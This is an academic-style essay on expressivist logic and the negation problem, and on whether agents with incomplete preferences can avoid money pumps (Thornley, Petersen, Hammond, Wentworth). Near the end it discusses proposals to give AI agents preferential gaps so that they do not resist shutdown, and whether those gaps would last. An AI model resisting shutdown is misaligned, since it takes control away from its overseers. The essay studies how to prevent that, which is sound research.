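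Gibbard's account needs to allow for indifference to handle negation correctly. If *a* and *b* are the only options and no hyperplan permits both, rejecting "*a* is forbidden" leaves only the hyperplan that permits *a* alone, so anyone who thinks *a* permissible must think *b* forbidden. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, reads Gibbard as excluding hyperplans that permit both. Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, replies that contrary acts can tie for best on a hyperplan. Gibbard's formal definition supports Silk, since it lets a hyperplan permit several acts.

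Dreier's own answer, as Silk reports it, defines indifference through strict preference, which turns the small-improvement test into a definition. People are indifferent between two options if they prefer neither to the other, prefer both to exactly the same things, and prefer exactly the same things to both. Suppose someone prefers eleven jellybeans to ten but has no preference between a doughnut and either amount. They are undecided between the doughnut and the ten jellybeans, rather than indifferent, because they prefer eleven jellybeans to ten but not to the doughnut.

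Silk gives the counterexample of Chip, who has never compared vanilla with chocolate ice cream. He prefers winning the lottery to either flavour and prefers either flavour to being stabbed. If he has no other preferences, the definition counts him as indifferent between the flavours, though he is undecided. Dreier replies that people also have preferences over lotteries, which will nearly always distinguish indifference from indecision. The definition therefore needs a rich domain, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does. Silk adds that presenting Chip with new options may cause him to form the preference he lacked.

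The definition also counts as undecided a parent who can save only one of two children and, after full reflection, ranks neither rescue above the other. A free box of tissues with one rescue would not settle the matter, so the parent has a preferential gap, but is no longer making up their mind. Silk distinguishes the three conditions by how people choose:

- An indifferent person treats the two options alike on every menu.
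- A person with a settled gap will take either when only those two are available, but does not treat them alike on every menu.
- An undecided person puts off choosing.

Suppose Alice ranks three beers, from best to worst, *x*, *y*, *z* by taste and *y*, *z*, *x* by smell, and has no way to weigh taste against smell. She is willing to take either *x* or *z* when offered those two, but she isn't indifferent between them, because she is willing to take *x* over *y* but never *z* over *y*. Putting off a choice is weaker evidence of indecision, because people also do it when they are busy, and undecided people sometimes can't wait. So Silk treats choices as revealing these attitudes, not as constituting them.

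Gibbard can answer more simply that the indifferent person has permitted both acts and the undecided person hasn't. But this makes permitting an attitude in its own right, which raises the question of why it conflicts with forbidding.

### Three places for a negation

The philosopher Nicholas Unwin pointed out that a report of a moral judgment has three places for "not". Suppose that thinking an act wrong is disapproving of it. Schroeder shows that one of the negated judgments then has no counterpart:

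| Judgment | Attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks whistling is wrong | Jon disapproves of whistling |
| Jon does not think whistling is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of whistling |
| Jon thinks whistling is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks not whistling is wrong | Jon disapproves of not whistling |

"Whistling is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of any act. Suppose it expressed disapproval of some act *x*. To explain the conflict with disapproval of whistling, *x* would have to be incompatible with whistling. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" would express disapproval of some act *y* that is incompatible with not whistling. Anyone who does *x* is not whistling, and anyone who does *y* is whistling, so *x* and *y* are incompatible. The two judgments should therefore conflict, but most people accept both.

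Expressivists therefore add an attitude of tolerance. In Gibbard's later terms, forbidding corresponds to disapproval and permitting to tolerance. Schroeder objects that familiar conflicts, such as those between beliefs or between intentions, arise when someone has the same attitude towards incompatible things. Disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same thing, and expressivists were supposed to explain why they conflict. More complex sentences add to the problem. "Lying is wrong and stealing is wrong" does not express simple disapproval, so its negation does not express simple tolerance, and each new construction seems to need another attitude with further unexplained conflicts.

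Schroeder thinks hyperplans don't help. Gibbard assigns to a negated judgment all the hyperplans that the original judgment excludes. This describes a state of mind as whatever conflicts with the original one, but gives no reason to think that anything fits the description. The father on the river bank is sure that exactly one of the two rescues is permissible, but his case does not show that restrictions on decisions can produce such a state. A realist will say that he simply has a belief about which acts are right.

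Pérez Carballo (2019), in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, replies that realists have the same problem. They explain the conflict between two moral beliefs by assuming that it is inconsistent to believe incompatible things. Yet someone can consistently think *p* somewhat likely and not-*p* somewhat likely, so the realist still has to say why belief is different. Cyclic preferences also seem to conflict, although their contents are not incompatible. Expressivists can give their explanation the same form as the realist's by saying that it is inconsistent to accept two systems of norms that have no complete norm in common. Dreier worries that, in moves of this kind, the conflict may seem obvious only because people already think of moral sentences as describing facts. Pérez Carballo shows that both sides need to explain the conflict, but does not explain it.

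Gibbard can explain more about simple decisions, because he identifies them by their role in producing action. A person who permits and forbids the same act both keeps it available and rules it out. This makes the conflict about as intelligible as one between intentions, which Schroeder accepts as a respectable model. It is less clear that every complex judgment has such a role. Simon Blackburn described accepting a disjunction as being "tied to a tree", meaning that someone who rejects one branch is committed to taking the other. The father fits this description, but as Silk observes, the expressivist then has to explain how this new attitude relates to the old ones.

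### Schroeder's repair

Schroeder solves the problem by giving disapproval an internal structure. He introduces a general positive attitude, being for something, and analyses disapproval of whistling as being for blaming people for whistling. Thinking that whistling is not wrong is then being for *not* blaming people for whistling. The analysis can distinguish all three negations, and the two judgments now conflict because they are the same attitude with incompatible contents.

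The other connectives work in the same way. Geach's own example was the argument that lying is wrong, that if lying is wrong then getting your little brother to lie is wrong, and therefore that getting him to lie is wrong. Someone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion is

1. for blaming people for lying;
2. for either not blaming people for lying or blaming them for getting little brothers to lie;
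3. for not blaming them for getting little brothers to lie.

Nobody could do all three things, so the argument is valid provided that being for incompatible things is inconsistent.

Schroeder thus gets a closed type of attitude from a closed domain, the things one can be for. The logic belongs to these things, which have negations and disjunctions, whereas Gibbard locates it in what simple decisions exclude.

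The repair creates a problem for sentences that mix fact and morality. "Lying is wrong and grass is green" conflicts with both "lying is not wrong" and "grass is not green". If the mixed sentence expresses a belief, Schroeder can't explain its conflict with "lying is not wrong" in the same way, and if it expresses being for something, he can't explain its conflict with "grass is not green". He concludes that expressivists must analyse belief itself as being for something. He thinks they should try, although he is not an expressivist and considers the view increasingly implausible. Gibbard's pairs of worlds and hyperplans represent mixed judgments without any such theory of belief.

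### Can every state of mind be completed?

Gibbard's principle of commitment appeals to every hyperstate a person could reach without changing their mind. Morton objects that this does not account for people's beliefs about their own ignorance. Someone may have no idea whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and know this. To reach a hyperstate without changing their mind, they must form a view while still believing they have none. They might then believe both that the next prime minister will be a woman and that they do not believe this.

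Counting only the hyperstates of possible thinkers excludes such combinations. But a thinker with an opinion on everything would notice this and so believe that their opinions were complete. The principle would then commit ordinary people to believing that their own opinions are complete, which is false.

If peculiar hyperstates count too, they may have too little in common. One could include a verdict on every particular act and also the false belief that some act remains undecided. Gibbard uses the principle to argue for general claims, such as that some natural property belongs to all and only the permissible acts. A peculiar hyperstate might reject such a claim even though its verdicts on particular acts supported it.

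Much of the objection disappears if the completions are pairs of worlds and hyperplans rather than states of mind. There is nothing odd about a possible world in which the next prime minister is a woman and a certain person has no view on the matter, and the general truths in such a world must agree with the particular ones. In his reply to commentators, Gibbard reports a related point from Robert Stalnaker, that "grass is green, though I don't believe it" is easier to handle if one begins with contents. But if one does, disagreement between states of mind no longer explains why two contents conflict.

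Morton also doubts that unlimited planners can guide limited ones, since people make many plans only because they are limited. For example, nobody who knew every train time would plan to check the timetable. This objection is less damaging, because a hyperplan also covers situations where the agent lacks information and can require checking the timetable in those.

### Hyperplans as a model

In *Modeling with Hyperplans*, Yalcin recommends starting with contents. He treats hyperplans as abstract objects, like possible worlds in the standard model of belief, and uses them to describe what a state of mind excludes. The view is still expressivist because it describes what Holmes's mind is like if he thinks he must pack, without mentioning normative facts.

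Gibbard starts with states of mind because he thinks possible worlds may not be as independent of thinkers as they seem. It is impossible to drink water without drinking H₂O, but someone ignorant of chemistry can coherently suppose that a person does. Gibbard argues that to capture what people can coherently think, a theorist needs to specify possibilities in terms of thought. Yalcin doubts this, but says that even if Gibbard is right, neither approach has an advantage over the other.

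Yalcin also gives up the attempt to reduce normative judgment to planning. He considers normative judgment a distinct kind of state, which theorists can model without reducing it to another, as they already do with belief and preference. This avoids the problem of the man who decides to start with his left foot without thinking that he ought to. But it also abandons the idea that made Gibbard's account attractive, that complex judgments come from simple decisions.

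Yalcin's changes to the model raise another difficulty for the principle of commitment. Suppose Holmes thinks he must pack because he might still catch the train. He then learns that it is too late and concludes that he needn't pack, although he hasn't changed his views about what to do given each body of information. If learning a fact only removes pairs, a judgment that held in all the old pairs should hold in those that remain. Yalcin therefore makes what a hyperplan permits depend on a body of information. Gibbard answers that what Holmes must do at a later time depends on what he knows then. Either way, a judgment based on ignorance need not hold in a completed state where the ignorance is gone, so the principle must apply to judgments that specify the information they depend on.

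### Preferences instead of plans

Silk keeps the attempt to build normative judgments from a practical attitude, but replaces permitting and forbidding with weak preference. His theory, ordering expressivism, borrows from linguistics, where a standard analysis of "must" uses an ordering of possible worlds. "Alice has to help the poor" is true, relative to an ordering, if she helps in all the worlds that rank highest. Silk interprets the ordering as the speaker's preferences:

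- "Alice has to help" expresses a state in which she helps in all of one's most preferred alternatives.
- "Alice doesn't have to help" expresses a state in which she does not help in some of them.

No ordering has both features. Both judgments come from the same attitude, so Silk needs no primitive conflict between requiring and permitting. He also doesn't need incompatible contents, because preferences can conflict in other ways, such as by forming a cycle.

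Silk represents an undecided person as a set of orderings, one for each way of making up their mind. The father's set would contain an ordering that ranks rescuing his daughter first and another that ranks rescuing the strangers' children first, but none that permits both options. Neither preference nor decision by itself provides a single state for the disjunction, so Silk uses a set of completions, as Gibbard did.

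Mixed disjunctions, such as "the train has gone or I must pack", need a further explanation. Schroeder objects that if the only states of mind are factual beliefs, preferences and combinations of the two, then anyone who accepts this disjunction must already accept one of its disjuncts. Silk answers with conditional preferences. Suppose Holmes doesn't know whether the train has gone, and prefers packing if it has not and staying put if it has. The disjunction holds in both cases, but "the train has gone" fails in the first and "I must pack" fails in the second. Holmes therefore accepts the disjunction without accepting either disjunct. Decision theorists already study this state of mind.

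Silk's theory moves the problem of closure to the axioms of preference. By his definitions, nobody whose preferences form a single ordering could think both that Alice has to help and that she doesn't have to. Anyone who does think both must have preferences that fit no single ordering, and calling this a fault requires showing that preferences should fit one. Silk admits that he still has to explain why incoherent preferences are incoherent, but he considers it progress to have reduced an obscure problem to a familiar one.

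Appealing to the axioms is progress only if the arguments for them are of the right kind. Money-pump arguments appeal to what an agent stands to lose, but it would be strange if "you must pack" contradicted "you needn't pack" only because someone could exploit a person who accepted both.

The theory also does not require people to close their preferences, that is, to hold every preference that their other preferences entail. To explain why some judgments conflict, Silk needs only the claim that rational preferences fit at least one ordering. An agent can satisfy this condition, called extendability, without closing its preferences.

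### Assent and dissent

Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, begin with the attitudes people express by answering "yes" or "no" to a question. They explain words by the attitudes that one can infer from their use. For "not" and "wrong", the main rules are as follows:

- Assenting to a proposition conflicts with dissenting from it.
- Assenting to "not *p*" commits a person to dissenting from *p*.
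- Assenting to "whistling is wrong" commits a person to disapproving of whistling, and disapproving of it commits them to assenting.

Someone who assents to "whistling is not wrong" is thus committed to dissenting from "whistling is wrong". If they also disapprove of whistling, they are committed to assenting to "whistling is wrong", which conflicts with the dissent. Gibbard needs no separate attitude of tolerance, and "not" means the same here as in "whistling is not legal".

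Incurvati and Schlöder argue that dissent is weaker than assent to a negation. If the two were the same, dissent would explain nothing. Suppose a commentator is asked whether X or Y will win an election and answers, "No, X or Y or Z will." The commentator dissents from "X or Y will win" without assenting to "neither X nor Y will win". This distinction also bears on Silk's complaint against Gibbard that disagreeing with a prohibition need not amount to permitting the act, because one may think it best to take no stance. Similarly, one can dissent from "leaving is wrong" without assenting to "leaving is not wrong".

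Incurvati and Schlöder still treat the conflict between assent and dissent as basic. They defend this by pointing out that Schroeder also assumes that certain attitudes conflict when their contents do. Their assumption has the advantage that assent and dissent can be observed in ordinary conversation, unlike the endless series of attitudes Schroeder objects to. They also treat "perhaps" as expressing a third attitude, weak assent, which they use to explain "might". Their account can therefore cover claims such as "the keys might be on the shelf", which Gibbard's pairs leave out.

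Like Gibbard's logic, their rules determine what people are committed to, not which attitudes they hold. A person who is shown an inference must either accept its conclusion or admit to a mistake.

### Closed judgments, open decisions

Gibbard assumes a small part of the logic and derives the rest. He assumes that permitting an act conflicts with forbidding it, and that an agent can't coherently forbid every alternative. All the rival theories also take some conflict between attitudes as basic, so this is not a special fault in his account. The conflicts among complex judgments follow from these assumptions alone. For example, the father's judgment that exactly one rescue is permissible conflicts with judging both permissible, because no hyperplan fits both judgments.

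The construction therefore answers the charge that an expressivist needs endlessly many unexplained conflicts, but it does not show that every set of hyperplans has a corresponding state of mind. A handful of acts already gives thousands of sets, and nobody has been in most of the corresponding states. Gibbard establishes closure for possible judgments, and each person's actual judgments may fall far short of it.

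The account establishes less about decisions. Someone who requires two things of themselves is committed to requiring both together, but the logic does not imply that they must make a third decision, or when. It also does not apply to what they settle by picking. Any requirement to make the third decision would have to come from the purpose of decisions, such as coordinating a person's activities.

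## Does an agent lose anything by leaving its preferences unclosed?

If unclosed preferences lead to losses, an agent has a practical reason to close them, whichever norm of rationality is correct. The usual evidence for such losses is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. Money pumps make a strong case against conflicting preferences but a weaker one against missing preferences, because an agent with missing preferences can often avoid the loss by remembering what it has given up and looking ahead.

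### Conflicting preferences and missing preferences

Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and starts with *a*. In the standard pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* describes, it trades *a* for *c*, trades *c* for *b*, and then pays a small sum to trade *b* for *a*. It ends up with *a* again and less money. Philosophers call such a pump forcing because the agent prefers what it gets to what it gives up at every step, so its own preferences lead to the loss.

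The agent that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but has no view on *a* and *c*, can lose money too. If it starts with *a*, it may trade it for *c*, since it has no preference against doing so. It will then pay a cent to trade *c* for *b* and another to trade *b* for *a*, ending up where it started but two cents poorer. Its preferences favour only the last two trades, so it could have refused the first without acting against any of them. It could also have worked out, when offered the first trade, that it should prefer *a* to *c*. The money pump therefore gives it a reason to derive the missing preference by the time of that trade, but not before.

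### One sweetened option

When an agent has a permanent gap, its other preferences may not imply any preference that would fill it. Let *A* be a Fabergé egg, *A*⁺ the egg with a dollar, and *B* a lost wedding album. The agent prefers *A*⁺ to *A* and has a gap between *B* and each of them. It starts with *A*⁺, and someone offers it *B* in exchange for *A*⁺, then *A* in exchange for *B*. The agent may accept both offers and end up with the egg but not the dollar. If it decides on each offer by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time.

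These preferences are closed under transitivity, because the single preference for *A*⁺ over *A* implies no further preferences. If something is wrong with them, the problem is their incompleteness.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley credits a pump of this form to Ruth Chang and points out that it is non-forcing, meaning the agent could refuse either trade without acting against a preference. To avoid the pump, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has traded *A*⁺ for *B* keeps *B* when offered *A*. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it does not prefer *A* to *B*.

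Whether the two trades involve a mistake depends on what a gap in preferences is. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with one in law, and distinguishes two readings. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what they are. If they are indeterminate, several complete rankings describe the person equally well. Any such ranking with *A*⁺ above *A* must put *B* below *A*⁺ or above *A*. In the first case, trading *A*⁺ for *B* was a mistake, and in the second, trading *B* for *A* was. Someone who makes both trades has definitely acted against a preference, although it is indeterminate which trade was wrong. If the preferences are incomplete, neither trade is a mistake taken alone.

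### What the rule requires of the agent

Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember options it has turned down. An agent offered *A* for *B* must refuse if it earlier turned down *A*⁺, but may accept if it started with *B*. If the agent's preferences are transitive, though, it can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, because the better one rules out everything the worse one does.

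The rule also requires foresight. Without it, an agent might give up *A*⁺ expecting to get *B*, then have to choose between *A* and a chipped egg. Both are worse than *A*⁺, so the rule would forbid both. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and reasons backwards from the last one.

Thornley proves that if we also assume strict preference is transitive, the rule never makes the agent act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down *X* and now has a choice between *Y* and *Z*. The rule conflicts with the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, so that the rule forbids *Y*, and also prefers *Y* to *Z*. By transitivity, the agent then prefers *X* to *Z*. Both remaining options are worse than *X*, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept *X*.

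This last assumption is attitude closure. The agent with no view on how *a* compares with *c* does not satisfy it, and can end up having to either break the rule or act against a preference. If it has given up *a* for *c* and someone then offers it *b*, it prefers *b* to *c*, but the rule forbids taking *b* because it prefers *a* to *b*.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule that also works for this agent. The agent considers every outcome it could reach and eliminates any that is worse than another. It also eliminates any outcome it ranks equally with an eliminated one. If several acceptable plans remain, it avoids those that were worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Suppose the agent can keep *a* or move on to a choice between *b* and *c*. It eliminates *b* because *b* is worse than *a*, and *c* because *c* is worse than *b*. It therefore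 keeps *a* without comparing *a* with *c*.

Petersen proves that if an agent knows its options in advance and its preferences are Suzumura consistent (no cycle of preferences contains a strict one), it never ends up with an eliminated outcome under this rule. Such an agent loses nothing by leaving out the preferences that transitivity would add.

Unforeseen choices are more dangerous. An agent that sees only a choice between *a* and *c* may take *c*, and then discover that it can trade *c* for *b*. If it makes that trade, it ends up with *b*, which is worse than the *a* it gave up. Closure protects agents from this, so Petersen adds transitivity as an assumption for agents unaware of some later choices.

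Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences. If the money pump for completeness fails, the others give an agent with incomplete preferences no reason to satisfy those axioms either. The axioms may still be good ones, but defending them requires a different argument.

### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond has defended expected utility since the 1980s with an argument that doesn't depend on any particular series of trades. It concerns decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and that end in consequences. A behaviour norm specifies which moves are acceptable at each choice. It may accept several moves, but it must always accept at least one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, uses four premises:

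1. Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite decision tree that one can build from the given consequences.
2. Consistency: at any point in a tree, the norm accepts the same moves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. Consequentialism: if the same lotteries over consequences are achievable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.
4. Continuity: if a move stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach certain positive values, it is acceptable at those values.

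The first three imply that behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If continuity also holds, expected utility can represent this ranking. Continuity rules out, for example, an agent that always maximises the chance of one prize and considers other prizes only to break ties.

Completeness requires almost no further assumptions. For any two lotteries, some decision tree offers a choice between just those two, and at least one of them must be acceptable under the norm. In the revealed ranking, an acceptable lottery is at least as good as the other, so an agent that would accept either because its preferences have a gap counts as indifferent.

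The other premises then rule out the pattern in the sweetened case. Suppose the agent accepts either option when choosing between *A*⁺ and *B* or between *A* and *B*, but accepts only *A*⁺ when choosing between *A*⁺ and *A*. In each of the following trees, it can take one option at once or go on to a choice between the other two. By consistency, it accepts the same options in the later choice as it would if offered that choice alone. The last column lists the sets of outcomes it might accept, depending on whether it first accepts the immediate option, going on, or both.

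| Immediate option | Later choice | Possible sets of accepted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| *A*⁺ | *B* or *A* | {*A*⁺}, {*A*, *B*}, {*A*⁺, *A*, *B*} |
| *B* | *A*⁺ or *A* | {*B*}, {*A*⁺}, {*A*⁺, *B*} |
| *A* | *A*⁺ or *B* | {*A*}, {*A*⁺, *B*}, {*A*⁺, *A*, *B*} |

The same outcomes are achievable in all three trees, so consequentialism requires the accepted set to be the same in each. No set appears in all three rows, so no agent with this pattern can satisfy the premises.

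An agent that remembers and looks ahead avoids the contradiction by giving up consistency. In the first tree, once it has turned down *A*⁺, it accepts *B* but not *A*. In the third, it doesn't take *A* at once, because it sees that *A*⁺ is still available. It therefore accepts *A*⁺ and *B* in every tree, as consequentialism requires. But it refuses *A* in the first tree, although it would accept *A* if *A* and *B* had been its only options from the start.

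Hammond regards consistency as almost a tautology. Once an agent reaches a point in the tree, it faces only the rest of the tree, and an earlier plan no longer constrains it. If the agent's past resolutions matter, Hammond says, they belong in the description of the consequences. "*A*" and "*A* after giving up *A*⁺" are then different consequences, and the agent can treat them differently without violating consistency. But the unrestricted domain will then contain a tree that offers "*A* after giving up *A*⁺" to someone who never had *A*⁺, which makes no more sense than the impossible acts in Savage's domain. Including history in the consequences therefore makes Hammond's first premise harder to defend.

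### The restatement in terms of regret

Hammond (2022) reformulates the argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. A consequence is regrettable in this sense if it results from a mistake the agent could have recognised beforehand, not from bad luck. Hammond borrows Savage's example of a man who is about to add a radio to the car he is buying, raising the price from $2,134.56 to $2,228.41. He then realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

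The new theory gives the agent a preference relation for each possible event. These relations are "prerational" if some behaviour rule, defined for every finite decision tree, avoids regrettable consequences at every stage. The rule only has to exist, and the agent need not follow it. Hammond proves that the relations are prerational exactly when each one is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and together they satisfy a strengthened sure-thing principle, which excludes events of probability zero.

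The restatement shows more clearly where completeness comes from. By definition, every menu contains at least one option that is not regrettable, and *y* is at least as good as *z* if choosing *y* over *z* is not regrettable. Someone with a gap between the egg and the album would regret neither choice, so the definition classes them as indifferent, although Hammond says that the theorem excludes incomparable consequences. They then count as indifferent between *B* and *A*⁺ and between *B* and *A* while preferring *A*⁺ to *A*, which violates transitivity.

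Consistency is also implicit in the phrase "at every stage". An agent that has turned down *A*⁺ must judge *A* and *B* as if *A*⁺ had never been available. Yet an agent that wanted to avoid predictable regret would guard against giving up *A*⁺ and ending with *A*, and Thornley's rule prevents this.

### Trees that the agent will never meet

Hammond's unrestricted domain is another form of domain closure. The norm must cover every tree made by joining two decision trees with a choice or a chance event, and three outcomes are enough to build infinitely many trees this way.

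The proof needs particular trees from this collection. Suppose the agent with the sweetened option might face the first two trees in the table, or a choice between any two options, but never the third tree. It can then accept only *A*⁺ in both trees and satisfy the other premises while keeping its gap.

Hammond defends the unrestricted domain on the grounds that a narrower theory could not handle some problems that might conceivably arise, and that a complete ethical theory should handle even purely hypothetical ones. This is a reasonable demand on a theory of what anyone ought to do. It has less force for a particular agent with a limited range of tasks, because that agent can't lose anything through its behaviour in decision trees it never meets. To make a prediction about such an agent, we would need evidence about the trees it does meet.

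Few agents know exactly which choices lie ahead, so most need a way to handle new ones. But they don't need complete preferences for this, because a rule like Petersen's applies to any finite tree. An agent that follows it can satisfy the unrestricted domain condition and still have gaps in its preferences. The proof depends on domain closure, but it also assumes consistency, and such an agent rejects that premise.

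Hammond acknowledges limits of this kind. In 1992 he compared ethical choice with chess, where each player has an optimal strategy but it is far too complex for anyone to find. In 2022 he deferred the case of people who must plan with a simplified decision tree and then meet branches it left out.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences are costly even if no trader sets out to exploit them. Wentworth had earlier held the opposite view. Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a trade only if both prefer the new topping. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

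| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a gap between anchovy and each of these, which is the pattern of *A*⁺, *A* and *B*. They refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy because John objects, and anchovy for pepperoni because David objects. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

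They can do better by signing a contract in advance to give up some of their vetoes. For example, suppose they have a ¼ chance of starting with mushroom and otherwise start with anchovy. They will receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
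| Keep both vetoes | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Accept every offer | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Always accept anchovy, accept pepperoni one time in three | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 1.5 | 2.75 |

David would refuse to sign a contract to accept every offer, because it would reduce the chance of anchovy too much. The randomised contract keeps that chance at ¾ and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both parties gain.

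Wentworth and Lorell argue that some randomised contract can do this whenever preferences have this pattern, and that preferences without the pattern fit a utility function. An agent with such gaps would therefore have a reason to change its preferences until a utility function described them. They admit it is odd that John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. They suggest this set-up fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process shapes an agent's preferences beforehand.

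### The replies

Thornley answered in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only agents that turn down a trade if it scores worse on any of their utility functions. An agent that looks ahead can do better while keeping its gaps. If it starts with *A* and sees that it can trade *A* for *B* and then *B* for *A*⁺, it makes at least the first trade. Thornley calls the rule behind this the Caprice Rule, after Brian Weatherson's similar rule for agents with several probability functions. An agent that doesn't look ahead may keep *A* and miss the dollar, but it won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

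Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent must choose between *A* and *B*, and there are two equally likely situations. In the first, taking *B* would lead to an offer of *A*⁺, and in the second, taking *A* would lead to an offer of *B*⁺. If the agent chooses *A* with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. If the situations instead have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing *B* reduces this risk only to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and then the agent can use the Caprice Rule.

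Wentworth replied that looking ahead is not enough, because real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. When John and David decide whether to accept anchovy, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth suspected that small decision trees obscure this problem because most trades have no chance of happening in them. He also noted that the agents in Thornley's examples are at best indifferent between keeping their gaps and completing their preferences.

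Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose that if the agent trades *A* for *B*, it has an even chance of then being offered *A*⁺, which it would accept. Its initial choice is therefore between keeping *A* and a lottery with even chances of *A*⁺ and *B*. If it prefers one, it takes that one, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

Another commenter objected that keeping *A* still looks like a mistake. If the offer comes, the agent could have had *A*⁺ instead, and if it doesn't, the agent would have had *B*, which is no worse than *A*. Thornley replied that when there is a gap between two options, one can be no worse than the other without being at least as good. Someone might reasonably have no preference between a career as an accountant and a gamble that almost certainly leads to a career as a musician, with a tiny chance of the accounting career at one dollar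 more.

A principle that required the agent to prefer the gamble in such cases would also produce cycles, as Thornley points out. For example, take three gambles whose outcomes depend on three equally probable states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | *A*⁺ | *B* | *A* |
| Gamble 2 | *A* | *A*⁺ | *B* |
| Gamble 3 | *B* | *A* | *A*⁺ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1 and no worse in the other states. Gamble 2 is related to gamble 3 in the same way, and so is gamble 3 to gamble 1. The principle therefore requires a cycle of strict preferences among gambles that offer identical chances of identical outcomes. This is a strong reply, because the principle that is supposed to fix a gap would expose the agent to a forcing money pump.

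Thornley does accept that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and he thinks the same points apply to versions of this principle that compare only the probabilities of outcomes. One of these versions applies to the egg and album hidden in two closed boxes, with a dollar added to the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances of egg and album, so the agent should prefer the left one. If it doesn't form this preference and takes the right box, it gives up a dollar without improving its chances of anything. This is the clearest loss from leaving a preference unclosed, although the agent never ends up with something it likes less than what the other box contained.

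The commenter later accepted that the Caprice Rule protects an agent from money pumps, and suggested that making a plan and sticking to it would defeat the other money pumps too. Thornley answered that an agent with cyclic preferences has to act against a strict preference at some point to stick to its plan. An agent with gaps in its preferences never does, because its plan only settles choices that its preferences leave open.

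Bales (*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, 2023) also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility cannot be used to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, the prediction needs three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Thornley's rule is a counterexample to the second claim. The third is also doubtful unless people know something about the agent's utilities.

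### Do the gaps survive?

The rules that protect an agent may gradually remove the gaps in its preferences. Once the agent has turned down *A*⁺, it will never again choose *A* over *B*, so it acts as if it had come to prefer *B*. When a commenter raised this, Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences move towards completeness, but replied that they become complete only after it has chosen from a wide enough range of options, which may never happen.

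Petersen proves limits on the process for agents that discover new choices as they go, provided there are no chance events. If the new choices involve no new options, the agent can still choose freely between the options it originally considered acceptable. If new options appear, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but not all. Suppose the agent can compare any two eggs with different sums of money attached, and any two albums likewise, but never an egg with an album. If it turns down an egg with five dollars, it must refuse every egg with less. It can still choose freely between the best egg and the best album that remain. This result also assumes that preferences are transitive and that options fall into such groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but never options from different groups.

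Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so its preferences are still completed, just all at once. Petersen's paper compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen is concerned with which plans were open to the agent before it set off, while Wentworth's objection is about what it does afterwards.

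The dispute matters to AI developers because some researchers, including Thornley, propose deliberately giving AI agents preferential gaps so that they don't resist being shut down. Thornley concedes that such an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps, a serious limitation of the proposal. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, since changing them would lead it to choose against its current ones. But if an agent with a gap between *x* and *y* comes to prefer *x*, it will choose *x* over *y*, which it has no objection to now. By its present standards, it therefore loses nothing by giving up the gap.

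## What can an observer infer from an artificial agent's choices?

Developers who want to give an AI agent preferential gaps need a way to check that it has them. Their main evidence is the agent's choices, and most choices have several possible explanations. Economists use the term "identification" for the question of whether unlimited evidence of this kind would single out one explanation. For preferences, the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, and several of the usual ones are forms of closure.

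### Comparisons that nobody observed

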